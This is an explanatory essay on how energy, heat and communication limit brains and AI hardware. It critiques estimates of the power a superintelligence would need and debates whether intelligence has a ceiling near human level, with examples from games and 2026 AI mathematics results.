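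All these sums leave out the power a chip draws just by being on. *FCDC* (2026) found that the measured energy of an Nvidia A40 GPU, which draws about 70 watts when idle, was 20 to 1,800 times higher than such a sum. Karfakis and colleagues added idle power to their model, counted every memory access, and came within 3 to 7 per cent of the A100's measured energy. Energy per operation therefore predicts a chip's energy use well when the chip is busy but very poorly when it is mostly idle.

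### What a brain moves instead

An arriving spike opens more channels at a strong synapse than at a weak one, so a synapse stores its connection strength, or "weight", and applies it in the same place. Leugering (2024), in *Neuromorphic engineering*, identifies this as the main difference between brains and conventional computers, which keep memory and processors apart.

A neuron with 5,000 synapses sends one spike, carrying a few bits, down a branching axon. A chip without batching would have to fetch 5,000 weights, or 40,000 bits, to do the equivalent work. The brain doesn't have to move its weights because they are stored in the synapses, but sending a spike still takes more energy the longer the axon's branches are. By one estimate, the human cortex uses 35 times as much energy on communication as on computation.

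Dividing the brain's power by its rate of synaptic events gives 10 to 100 femtojoules per event. The trillion-weight model uses about 94 picojoules per weight when serving a single user, roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. With 100 requests in a batch, it uses about 2 picojoules per weight, or 20 to 200 times as much as the brain uses per event. Nobody knows whether a synaptic event does as much useful work as a multiplication and an addition, so these ratios could be too high or too low.

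*Brain performance in TEPS*, an older comparison by AI Impacts, leaves out arithmetic and uses a benchmark that measures how many connections in a huge random network a computer can follow per second. It put the brain at 18 to 640 trillion, against 23 trillion for the best machine of 2014, the supercomputer Sequoia. Sequoia drew about 8 million watts, so the brain used at least 300,000 times less energy per connection. Random networks are about the worst case for a computer because the next piece of data is rarely nearby, and AI software avoids such access patterns wherever it can.

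### Hardware that moves less data

Engineers can put memory closer to the processor. By Wittig's figures, reading a bit takes about 12 picojoules from memory elsewhere on the circuit board, 3.5 from HBM and 0.2 from memory bonded directly on top of the processor. Karfakis and colleagues simulated an A100 with memory stacked this way. The simulated chip, limited to 250 watts, generated text 1.85 times as fast as the real 400-watt chip, or about three times as much text per joule. Training was only 17 per cent faster, because it depends more on arithmetic.

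Processing in memory puts small processors on the memory chips themselves. Wittig says this cuts the energy of an access by more than 85 per cent. Ma and Patterson, of Google, credit it with 5 to 10 times the usual data rate per watt, compared with 2 to 5 times for processors on a separate chip close by. They still prefer the separate chip for data centres, because with processing in memory programmers must cut a model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that hardly communicate, and the processors must share a memory chip's tight limits on power and heat. Reading the memory cells takes energy however near the processor is. In simulations of one such design, *Sangam* (2025) found that calculation and communication took about 5 to 20 per cent of the energy and memory access took nearly all the rest.

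Analog in-memory computing comes closest to working like a synapse. The chip stores each weight as the conductance of a tiny device (how easily current flows through it) and represents each input as a voltage. Each device multiplies the two, because the current through it is its conductance times the voltage, and currents that meet in one wire add up. If two devices have conductances of 3 and 2 units and receive voltages of 4 and 5 units, they send 3 × 4 + 2 × 5 = 22 units of current into the wire. The weights never move, but the result is only as precise as the devices, and converting it back into digital form takes energy.

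These gains are mostly estimates and simulations, but one has been measured on IBM's NorthPole, a digital chip that spreads its memory among its processors. In 2023 Dharmendra Modha and colleagues reported that it recognised images with 25 times the energy efficiency of a GPU made with a comparable manufacturing process. NorthPole has 224 megabytes of memory, so a trillion-weight model would need more than 4,000 of the chips, and moving data between them would matter again. Ma and Patterson describe the same problem at Cerebras and Groq, which built chips around large on-chip memories but had to add external memory when language models outgrew the chips.

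NorthPole is a neuromorphic chip, meaning that it borrows from the brain's design. Other neuromorphic chips use artificial neurons that send spikes only when there is information to send, and some have no central clock. Leugering, who works in the field, admits that the field has produced few commercial products. He blames its culture more than its physics, because researchers have concentrated on tiny devices where saving a milliwatt hardly matters, and still often test their chips on recognising handwritten digits. He wants dense, three-dimensional chips that use tens of watts and compete directly with GPUs.

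Changing the model can also reduce communication. Wu and colleagues replaced the neurons in an image-recognition network with ones that have several branches, like dendrites. Each branch processes its own inputs, and the neuron then sends out a single result. A layer of 4 neurons with 4 branches of 4 inputs has 64 weights, the same as a layer of 8 ordinary neurons with 8 inputs each. With equal numbers of weights, the branched networks matched the ordinary ones using as few as a quarter as many neurons, which left a quarter as many results to pass between layers. The branches did not make the network more capable. Wu and colleagues suggest that reducing communication is also the main advantage of real dendrites, which is plausible, but experiments on an image classifier can't establish it.

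Optical links help move data over the distances between chips. Longer copper wires distort fast signals more, and correcting the distortion accounts for about 4 of the 5 picojoules per bit that a one-metre link uses. Light in a glass fibre loses very little over such distances, so an optical link uses nearly all its energy to convert signals to light and back. The clearest gain so far is in capacity. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) projects more than 64 trillion bits a second per GPU from optical links built into the chip package, compared with 14.4 trillion for present electrical ones. Nvidia said in 2025 that network switches with built-in optics were 3.5 times as energy-efficient as switches with plug-in optical modules, but that comparison did not include short copper wires.

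### A reply from a machine and a reply from a person

Vartziotis and colleagues checked their estimates against measurements by Caravaca and colleagues (2025), who recorded the GPU energy needed to read a 500-token prompt and write a 500-token reply:

| Weights in the model | Watt-hours per reply | Joules per reply |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.009 | 33 |
| 24 billion | 0.026 | 95 |
| 70 billion | 0.18 | 645 |
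| 72 billion | 0.23 | 840 |

Model size is only part of the explanation. With 4,000-token prompts and batches of 16, Vellaisamy and colleagues measured about 370 joules per request for a model with 1 billion weights, 11 times as much as for the 8-billion-weight model used here.

Leading companies publish little about their models, which may be much larger. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, including idle machines and cooling, or 0.10 watt-hours for the active AI chips alone. Replies that involve long reasoning use more.

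Suppose a person reads the same 500 tokens, about 375 words, and writes an answer of the same length in 20 minutes. A 20-watt brain uses 24,000 joules in that time, about 30 times as much as the two largest models in the table. The machine uses far more energy per synapse-like operation, but it finishes the job much faster and shares its hardware among users.

The factor of 30 depends on what is counted. If hard thinking adds 5 per cent to the brain's energy use, as Jamadar estimates, the person used only 1,200 joules more to answer than they would have at rest, less than twice what the larger models used. The person's whole body, however, uses about 100 watts. The measurements of the models leave out the rest of the data centre, which raises its energy use by about 56 per cent on average, according to a survey that Vartziotis and colleagues cite. The comparison also excludes the models'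 training and the person's schooling. The two answers may differ in quality, and a question that takes a person 20 minutes may take a model a few hundred tokens or many thousands.

### Does AI have a white-matter problem?

Werbos and Wack argue that AI is running into a "communication-energy wall" like the one large brains face, where white matter grows faster than gray matter. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, an operation called attention relates each token to all the earlier ones, so the number of pairs grows roughly as the square of the text's length. Werbos and Wack acknowledge that the mechanisms differ, since white matter takes up volume and attention takes up computation, but conclude that in both cases communication grows faster than computation until it limits further growth.

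White matter grows with the size of the brain, whereas attention grows with the length of the text even if the model stays the same size, so the two kinds of growth are not comparable. Vartziotis and colleagues calculate that a model given a prompt of *P* tokens reads earlier tokens *PR* + *R*(*R* − 1)/2 times while writing a reply of *R* tokens. That is about 375,000 readings if the prompt and reply are 500 tokens each. A reply ten times as long needs about 15 million, or 40 times as many. Doubling the weights while keeping the text the same only doubles the arithmetic.

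The square also comes from the algorithm, not from geometry, so programmers can remove it without changing the hardware. If each token attended to at most 1,000 others, a text ten times as long would need about ten times as many readings. Some newer models limit attention this way, and others, called state space models, replace it with a running summary of fixed size. These changes may make a model worse at using distant parts of a text, but no physical law prevents them. Werbos and Wack compare limited attention to the way primate brains connect a smaller share of their neurons as they grow. The comparison describes both reasonably well, but they offer no measurements of AI energy use to show that the same economics produced them.

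Communication does become harder as AI models grow, but for a different reason than in brains. A model too large for one chip's memory has to be split across several chips, which must then exchange data. In Caravaca and colleagues' measurements, the 70-billion-weight model used 19 times as much energy as the smallest model, with about 9 times as many weights. Splitting the model probably explains part of the excess, because 70 billion 16-bit weights take up 140 gigabytes and an H100 chip usually has 80 gigabytes of memory.

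The closest match to white matter is the edge of the chip. HBM connects along the processor's edges, so doubling a chip's width and height quadruples the area for processors but only doubles the length for memory connections. Ma and Patterson report that the speed of Nvidia's GPUs at 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Limited edge length is only one reason for that gap, but it is the kind of geometric constraint Werbos and Wack mean. Stacking memory on top of the processor avoids this constraint by using the chip's whole face for connections. However, heat from the thicker stack must then escape through the same surface, so each added layer leaves less power for the others.

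## Which of the brain's limits apply to machines?

Some of the brain's limits exist because it is part of an animal. It has to fit through the mother's pelvis at birth, run on what the animal can eat, and grow out of living cells. Other limits come from moving signals and heat through space, and these also apply to machines, though with very different values.

Several of the machine figures in the table below are for LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer that ranks first in TOP500 (2026), a list of the world's fastest. TOP500 lists its power as 42 million watts and its clock speed as 1.55 billion ticks a second. The power figure for the largest AI site comes from *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that uses satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate how much power such sites can draw. About 80 per cent of its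 estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It estimates that the largest site, which Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, can draw about 1,037 million watts.

| Limit | In brains | In machines | Does it apply to machines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth canal | A newborn's head must fit through the pelvis | Builders assemble a site at full size | No |
| Food supply | An ape can feed for only so many hours a day | Power stations supply electricity | No, but electricity can run short |
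| Power budget | About 20 watts | About 1 billion watts at the largest site | No |
| Protein channels | Random openings cause false spikes in the thinnest axons | Transistors contain no proteins | No, but they have noise of their own |
| Switching rate | Several hundred spikes a second | 1.55 billion clock ticks a second | No |
| Slow axons | About 0.5 to 120 metres a second | About 200 million metres a second in glass fibre | No |
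| Small inherited changes | Every intermediate form must survive and reproduce | Engineers can start again | No |
| Signal delay | About 20 milliseconds to cross the cortex | About 1 microsecond between computers in LineShine | Yes, relative to the clock |
| Heat removal | Blood arrives at body temperature | Pumps circulate a cooler liquid | Yes, at much higher power |
| Wiring and communication | White matter fills 35 per cent of the brain | Extra chips add less and less speed | Yes |
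| Faulty parts | Many synapses miss most spikes | One bad chip can stop thousands | Yes |

### Limits that machines escape

Engineers can change the materials a machine is made from. Sandberg points out that biology can use only what cells with one kind of metabolism can build, and that an organism has to build itself from the inside. No animal could have swapped its axons for glass fibre, because every intermediate version would have had to survive and reproduce. Engineers are constrained by earlier designs too, since a new chip usually has to run existing software and be made on existing production lines. But they can borrow a part from an unrelated design, which evolution can rarely do.

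Nothing in physics ties computation to the speed of neurons. *neuroAIx-Framework* describes a simulation of a small block of cortex that ran 20 times as fast as the real tissue. The simulation used 35 circuit boards that drew 929 watts, while a block of cortex that size uses a tiny fraction of a watt. The simulated neurons were also far simpler than real ones.

### Limits that return in another form

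Light in glass fibre travels about 4,000 kilometres in 20 milliseconds, the time an average signal takes to cross the human cortex. A machine could therefore spread across a continent and still have a brain's delays, but working at a brain's pace would leave most of its speed unused. Sending a message from one LineShine computer to the next takes 1.07 microseconds, or about 1,700 clock ticks, while a signal crosses the cortex in the time of only 10 to 20 spikes. The machine's delays are longer relative to its working steps, so programmers have to keep related work close together, much as a brain keeps it within modules.

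In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 of LineShine's computers. The average message between processors was 357 bytes, but network links work well only with messages of several thousand bytes. They got round this by copying the brain's delays. A simulated spike does not have to arrive until its axon would have delivered it, so the program could bundle spikes together and send them while it went on calculating.

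Adding computers to a brain simulation helped less once each one had little left to calculate. For a model half the size of a brain, going from 2,304 computers to 9,216 made the simulation 3.7 times as fast, but doubling the number again added only about 53 per cent. Even the full-sized simulation used about 1 per cent of the computers' peak arithmetic capacity, because fetching the synapses from memory took so long. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Twin Brain*, met the same problem with 14,012 GPUs and concluded that memory and communication limited their simulation, not calculation. AI models use hardware better because they send larger and more regular messages than simulated spikes, but they also gain less from each extra chip once communication takes most of the time.

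Heat limits how tightly engineers can pack a machine. NVIDIA plans for 40,000 of its new Rubin GPUs at a 100-million-watt site, or 2,500 watts per chip, including its share of everything else in the building. That is as much heat as 125 brains produce. Epoch AI assumes that cooling and other overheads raise a site's peak demand by 20 to 40 per cent. Designers can spread the chips further apart, but that makes the links between them longer.

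Faults also matter more as a machine grows. Meta reported in 2024 that 419 unexpected interruptions occurred during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. If faults rise in proportion to the number of chips, a million chips would have an interruption about every three minutes. Operators regularly save the state of the model so that they lose little work, and they keep spare chips ready. A brain doesn't need these measures because its neurons never all have to wait for one another.

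### A prediction of 10^15 watts

Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan argue in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023) that power will keep machines from outthinking people. Their equation is

*E*(ASI) = *E*(brain) × *f* × *G* × *s*

where *E*(ASI) is the power an artificial superintelligence would need and *E*(brain) is a brain's power, which they put at 12 watts. The factor *f* is how many times more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same work. *G* is the number of people the machine has to match, and *s* is how many times more capable than them it has to be. They set *s* at 3, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. With *f* at 2.7 × 10^13 and one person to beat, the machine needs 9.7 × 10^14 watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. If it has to beat all 8 billion of us together, it needs 7.8 × 10^24.

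The value of *f* comes from the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which simulated 10 million neurons of a mouse's cortex in fine detail. The energy figures give a different value from the published one:

1. The simulation drew 270,000 watts for about eight hours to reproduce one second of activity, which is 7.8 billion joules.
2. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so one second of its activity would take 7.8 × 10^13 joules.
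3. A real brain uses 12 joules in a second. Dividing gives an *f* of about 6.5 × 10^12.

Stiefel and Coggan instead multiplied a power ratio of 9 × 10^8 by the 30,000-fold slowness of the simulation. But the scaled-up simulation would draw 2.7 billion watts, and dividing that by 12 gives 2.25 × 10^8, so their ratio is four times too high. Correcting it lowers the prediction to about 2.3 × 10^14 watts, which is still nearly 200 times American generating capacity.

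Stiefel and Coggan's argument depends on the premise that a machine must match a detailed simulation of neurons. They accept that the machine need not copy the brain's structure, but insist that "the same amount of computation has to be carried out", and they measure that amount by what the simulation requires. They allow that leaving out biological detail might reduce the requirement by a factor of 1,000. That would lower their own prediction for one person to about 80 per cent of American capacity, and the corrected one to about 20 per cent.

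Simulating a system can take far more work than doing the same job another way. Sandberg gives the example of sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a computer microseconds and a person about an hour. At 12 watts, the person's brain uses 43,000 joules. A 150-watt laptop processor would use 0.015 joules, about 3 million times less, even if it took 100 microseconds. This gap doesn't show that brains can never match laptops, because people do most things without imitating a laptop's circuits. Likewise, the work needed to simulate a brain doesn't show that a computer can't match one without imitating neurons.

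Even among simulations, *f* depends heavily on the level of detail. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (2025) describes a model of a whole mouse cortex, with almost 10 million neurons, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. According to GeekWire, the model had hundreds of compartments per neuron and ran at most 32 times slower than real time. Fugaku draws about 30 million watts, so each simulated second took roughly a billion joules, an eighth of Blue Brain's figure.

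Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion much simpler neurons, which add up their inputs and fire at a threshold. Each second of brain activity took 65 seconds to simulate and used about 460 million joules, assuming 500 watts per GPU. With equally simple neurons, *Benchmarking Neuromorphic Hardware and Its Energy Expenditure* found the brain about 10,000 times as efficient as an analogue chip that imitates neurons electrically.

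| Source of the efficiency factor | *f* | Watts for a machine three times as capable as one person |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain, as published | 2.7 × 10^13 | 970 trillion |
| Blue Brain, recalculated | 6.5 × 10^12 | 230 trillion |
| Detailed mouse cortex on Fugaku, scaled up | 8 × 10^11 | 29 trillion |
| Simple neurons on GPUs | 4 × 10^7 | 1.4 billion |
| Simple neurons on an analogue chip | 10^4 | 360,000 |

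The figures in the lower rows are rough. Lu and colleagues' model has 47.8 trillion synapses, about half as many as Feng and colleagues' model, but its neurons fire much more often than real ones probably do. Scaling a slow simulation up to real time would also add communication.

None of these simulations thinks, either. Feng and colleagues left out learning, and saved computer memory by regenerating synapses from random numbers whenever a neuron fired. A network like that holds no knowledge, however many neurons it has. Stiefel and Coggan might reply that brains are intelligent because of the detail these simulations omit, and the simulations cannot rule that out.

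Working AI systems are better evidence. By the corrected equation, a machine doing one person's thinking needs 7.8 × 10^13 watts, so it should use about 10^17 joules to write an answer that takes a person 20 minutes. Language models with 70 billion weights use less than a thousand joules to write one. In 2026 AI systems also solved well-known open problems in mathematics, although the largest AI site can draw only about a millionth of the published 9.7 × 10^14 watts. Stiefel and Coggan do not count success in limited domains as intelligence, and require a machine to match the highest human abilities, including agency and adaptation. Their premise could still hold for some of those abilities, but they give no reason why these should need as much computing as simulating a brain when writing and mathematics do not.

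### How much arithmetic is a brain worth?

Sandberg wrote his 2016 essay partly in answer to the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who had argued that a computer with a brain's abilities would need more than 10 trillion watts. Krauss expected computers to take about 120 years to become efficient enough, assuming efficiency doubled 40 times at three years per doubling. Sandberg replied that efficiency had been doubling about every 1.6 years, which would cut the wait to about 63 years. He also calculated that Krauss's figure implied 4 × 10^20 operations a second, more than most estimates for the brain.

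He also objected more broadly that choosing a number of operations and converting it into energy "will give you any answer you want". One standard model of a neuron takes 1,200 operations to simulate a millisecond, while a simpler one that fires in similar patterns takes 13. If the brain is instead modeled as losing one bit per spike, the minimum power is less than a billionth of a watt. He concluded that the brain's energy use proves only that a system so efficient can exist. AI might work with compact, high-level representations, without the billions of spikes. This is a good argument against treating the brain's energy use as a minimum for AI, but it gives no estimate of how much energy AI does need.

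In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) tried to narrow the range. He consulted more than 30 experts and asked how many operations a second would be enough to do any task a brain can do, given the right software.

The estimate he trusts most starts from the brain's signals. If 10^14 to 10^15 synapses each receive 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive every second. At 1 to 100 operations per spike, that is 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second.

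Vision offers a rough check. A program that sorts photographs into a thousand categories needs about 10^9 operations per image. People can recognise ten images a second, and at that rate the program would need 10^10 operations a second. Carlsmith supposed that matching human vision on this task would take 100 times as much, and that the task uses 1 per cent of the visual cortex. If the visual cortex has 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons, the whole brain would need 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second. He calls his numbers for these steps "very made-up", so the agreement is only weak support.

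Nvidia's planned 100-million-watt site would perform up to 1.6 × 10^20 operations a second at 16-bit precision, or 1.6 trillion per joule. That ratio converts Carlsmith's estimates into power:

| Operations a second | Carlsmith's judgement | Power at Nvidia's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Low end of the plausible range | 6 watts |
| 10^15 | More likely than not enough | 630 watts |
| 10^17 | High end of the plausible range | 63,000 watts |
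| 10^21 | Less than a 10 per cent chance that more is needed | 630 million watts |

The largest AI site has enough capacity for even the last row. At 10^15 operations a second, *f* in Stiefel and Coggan's equation would be about 50, and their superintelligence would need about 1,900 watts.

These figures assume that chips run at their peak speed, which they rarely do, and that memory and communication keep up. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, adds that the experts he reached may have leaned towards low estimates. He compares his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough but not how few would do. The count also leaves out the bridge's design, and a machine with enough computing power would likewise still need someone to create its software.

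### Why an inefficient machine can still do more

The total work a machine does is its energy efficiency multiplied by its power and its running time, and a brain can't increase its power or running time by much. Someone who thinks hard for 2,000 hours a year over a 40-year career performs about 3 × 10^23 operations, by Carlsmith's middle estimate of the brain's speed. A billion-watt site full of Rubin chips, running at its peak, could do as many in three minutes. If the brain's true rate is 100 times higher, the site would need five hours. Matching the number of operations doesn't guarantee equal thinking, since poor software could waste them all, but low energy efficiency would not be what stopped the machine.

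Machines can copy what they have learned to other machines, while every child has to learn arithmetic afresh. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights is a file of 8 trillion bits, which one LineShine computer could send to another in about five seconds at full speed. Training a model takes far more computing than using it (Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that took about a billion times as much computing to train as to classify one image), but a company has to pay for the training only once.

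Copies of a model are most useful for work that is easy to divide up or check. Suppose one attempt at a proof has a 0.1 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one of a thousand independent attempts succeeds is 63 per cent, and a proof checker can pick it out. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain is smaller, and if the problem is beyond the model altogether, adding copies doesn't help.

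The simplest way for a machine to make up for inefficiency is to run for longer. If a problem has no deadline, a machine that runs at a hundredth of the speed needs a hundred times as long, and it can save its work and continue for months. A person can also return to a problem for years, but has to sleep, forgets some of the work, and eventually dies.

### What still limits the size of machines

The cost of large machines and the power they need are better reasons to doubt that machines can simply be scaled up than the brain's efficiency is. Epoch AI (2025) estimated that an AI data centre costs about $29 billion per billion watts of total power. A site as large as New Carlisle would cost about $36 billion, including cooling and other overheads.

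Epoch AI's records show that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centers has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Part of that growth came from better chips. If power had to double as often, a billion-watt site would grow to 30 billion watts in under three years and cost about $870 billion. That is about 5 per cent of the average load on the American grid and 2.5 per cent of China's. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, it would be about a quarter of Japan's power, half of France's and 90 per cent of Britain's, so few countries could supply it.

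Communication makes this worse for a single large system than for many small ones. A thousand separate copies of a model hardly need to exchange anything, so they can run at different sites on different grids. One model running on a million chips must constantly pass results between them, and experiments on LineShine show that doubling the hardware can increase speed by only half. The power needed to run ten times as many copies may therefore support a model much less than ten times as large.

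These limits are far above the brain's but not far above the largest machines. All US generating capacity, about 1.2 trillion watts, would supply roughly a thousand sites the size of New Carlisle. Adding power alone could therefore double the size of the largest system only about ten more times.

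## Could there be a ceiling that no hardware escapes?

If intelligence had a maximum that held for every machine, more chips and more power would help very little. François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, thinks it has one. If that maximum is also just above human level, then no system of any kind could be much smarter than people, in his sense of intelligence.

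### Chollet's conversion ratio

In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell quotes and disputes a social media post, written by Chollet no later than April 2026, that describes intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". On this view, raising intelligence is like making a ball rounder, and once the ball is nearly a sphere there is little left to gain. Chollet therefore thinks it is a mistake to imagine a future AI with an IQ of 10,000.

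The ratio comes from Chollet's earlier paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He distinguished this from skill because engineers can give a system as much skill as they like with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, and could probably learn other things in the same way, but a chess program may be able to do nothing else.

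His full formula averages over many tasks. For one task, at a given level of skill, it comes down to roughly

score = difficulty / (priors + experience)

Difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already encountered, priors are the useful knowledge built into it, and experience is the useful information it gets from practice. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at the same task, each with 1 unit of priors. If one needs 1 unit of experience and the other needs 9, the first scores five times as high. In *On a measure of intelligence*, Gurevich (2024) accepted efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but found the formal definition unconvincing.

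Such a ratio has a maximum because no learner can extract more from its evidence than the evidence contains. Suppose a learner must identify the right rule among a million equally likely ones by asking yes-or-no questions. Each answer can at best halve the possibilities, so even an ideal learner may need 20 questions. A learner who takes 25 could become at most 1.25 times as efficient, while one who takes 1,000 could become 50 times as efficient. Knowing that a maximum exists therefore doesn't tell us how close people are to it.

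### Are people close to the best possible ratio?

Towell takes Chollet to mean that they are. The main evidence is ARC, a set of puzzles Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People score about 85 per cent. AI systems did far worse for years, until OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5 per cent on the original version in December 2024 with a very large computing budget.

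ARC is weak evidence that people are near a maximum. Chollet designed the puzzles around priors as close as possible to those people are born with, so they suit human minds. A test capped at 100 per cent also can't show how few examples an ideal learner would need.

Differences between people are also a problem for the claim. If one pupil needs ten times as much teaching as another to learn algebra, the slower pupil is far from the best possible ratio. The claim could therefore hold only for the quickest learners.

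Towell's own first objection uses the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method is best on all possible problems. He argues that human assumptions suit the problems our ancestors faced, so any optimum we have reached is local to those problems. He is right that an optimum depends on the set of problems. But the theorem averages over every possible problem, including a vast number with no pattern to find, so it can't show that human assumptions fit physics or medicine badly.

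His second objection is stronger. People can hold only about seven items in mind at once, and writing 500 variables in a notebook does not let them see how all the variables interact. There are about 1.5 × 10^15 ways to choose seven variables out of 500. Someone who considered a new group every second would need 47 million years to finish, and would still miss any pattern that takes more than seven variables to see. Towell's example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which succeeded where decades of human work had not. Chollet could reply that AlphaFold learned from a huge number of known structures and so has skill, not intelligence. That may be correct by his definition, but the program still does something people can't.

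### What would machines gain at a fixed ratio?

Chollet treats processing speed, working memory and recall as separate from the ratio. He expects machines to be better at all three, though he thinks people can get most of the same benefits from external tools.

If he is right, a machine with exactly a human's ratio could still become far more capable than any human, because the ratio only sets how much the machine learns from each piece of experience. At 100 times human speed, it would get through a 40-year career in about five months. Tools don't close that gap, since a person with a calculator still thinks at the speed of a brain when deciding what to calculate.

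The machine would gain least where evidence arrives slowly. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years no matter how fast the researchers think. In a 2017 essay quoted at length in Morning Coffee's *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026), Chollet argued more broadly that a brain is one part of a larger process that includes tools, surroundings and culture, so progress would stay roughly linear no matter how clever the software became.

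Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He argued that big gaps in cognitive ability go with big gaps in power over the environment, as between humans and chimpanzees. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), he had already drawn a scale of intelligence, not based on measurements, on which the least able person and Einstein are far closer to each other than either is to a chimpanzee. The chimpanzee comparison is good evidence that surroundings alone do not determine what a mind can do. But it doesn't separate the effects of brains from those of culture, and a person raised without any culture would not do nearly so well.

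### Limits from mathematics and physics

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described AIXI, an ideal agent that no real computer could fully run. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations. It gives a program *L* bits long a weight of 2^(−*L*), so shorter programs count for more. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward. The learning half is based on Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s. If a program of *K* bits can generate a sequence of 0s and 1s, the squared errors in his method's predictions add up to at most about 0.35*K*, however long the sequence is.

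People fall far short of this. Suppose a 400-bit program, including its secret key, generates an endless stream of random-looking bits. The errors of Solomonoff's method can add up to at most about 139, and a blind guess counts as an error of 0.25, so the method could be reduced to blind guessing on at most about 550 of the bits. A person would be guessing forever, and so would any machine anyone could build, if the only way to find the key is to try keys one by one. At 10^21 keys a second, trying every 128-bit key would take about 11 billion years. AIXI is an upper bound so high that we can learn almost nothing from it about real machines. Its behaviour also depends on the programming language used to measure program length, and in 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a bad choice of language can make it act very badly.

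Some problems take too long for any computer to solve. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the time needed to play perfectly on an *n* by *n* chessboard grows exponentially with *n*. This limits perfect play, but a player can improve a great deal without being perfect.

Other systems are hard to predict because small errors grow. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, doubling the accuracy of the measurements extends the forecast by only two days. Errors in small eddies grow even faster, and meteorologists usually put the limit for predicting day-to-day weather at around two weeks. Computer forecasts are already useful for about ten days, much further ahead than a person could predict by looking at the sky.

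In a few narrow tasks, people are at or near the ceiling. A careful adult never loses at noughts and crosses. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that draughts ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. The champion Marion Tinsley lost fewer than ten games in more than 40 years, so even a perfect machine could rarely have beaten him. Nobody has shown that people are near a ceiling for thinking in general.

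### Are people already universal?

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers, who can in principle understand anything that any mind could. His argument builds on the fact that one general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. If thinking is a kind of computation, only limits of speed or memory could stop people from following the thoughts of an alien or AI.

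The weak point in Deutsch's argument is the step from running a program to understanding it. Someone who carried out a translation program with pencil and paper could translate Chinese without understanding the language. Deutsch must also assume that a brain can adopt any such program as its own way of thinking, and nobody has shown that it can.

Even if he is right, universality puts no ceiling on performance, because a system is either universal or it isn't. A computer that does 100,000 operations a second is as universal as a modern GPU, but it would need about eight months to produce one token from a model with a trillion weights. Universality also leaves Chollet's question open, because two universal minds could learn with very different efficiency.

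### Games

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The strongest programs are now rated about 3,600, while the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. By the standard formula, a player rated *D* points below an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)) per game, so a player rated 700 points lower would expect to score less than two points in 100 games. Programs mostly play each other, so the two rating scales don't match exactly, but the best programs are clearly stronger than any person.

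In 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. A year later AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing itself, beat that version 100–0, so the best human play was far below the ceiling for Go. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) studied 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021 and found that their decisions became clearly better after AlphaGo. Human brains could therefore play better than they had, given a stronger opponent to learn from, which counts against the neuron claim for this one skill.

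Chollet's ratio is harder to test this way. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, more than anyone could play in a lifetime, so it may well have a lower ratio than the people it would beat. Cannell estimates that the later AlphaZero learned from about as many games as a professional plays in ten years, which suggests otherwise.

### Mathematics in 2026

Open problems are a better test than games because nobody can look up the answers. In August 2026 OpenAI released solutions to ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) reported that each solution cost less than $2,000 in computing. On 6 October the company released 372 more results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that its model had tried about 4,000 open problems. Of the 372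 results, 63 per cent were full solutions and 27 per cent solved special cases, so the model fully solved roughly one in 17 of the problems it tried.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models. The hypothesis, about how prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025.

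Fast searching for counterexamples, which takes less insight than a general proof, would explain only part of this, because counterexamples made up just 21 per cent of the October results. djbinder found that among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples were a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results from the past decade.

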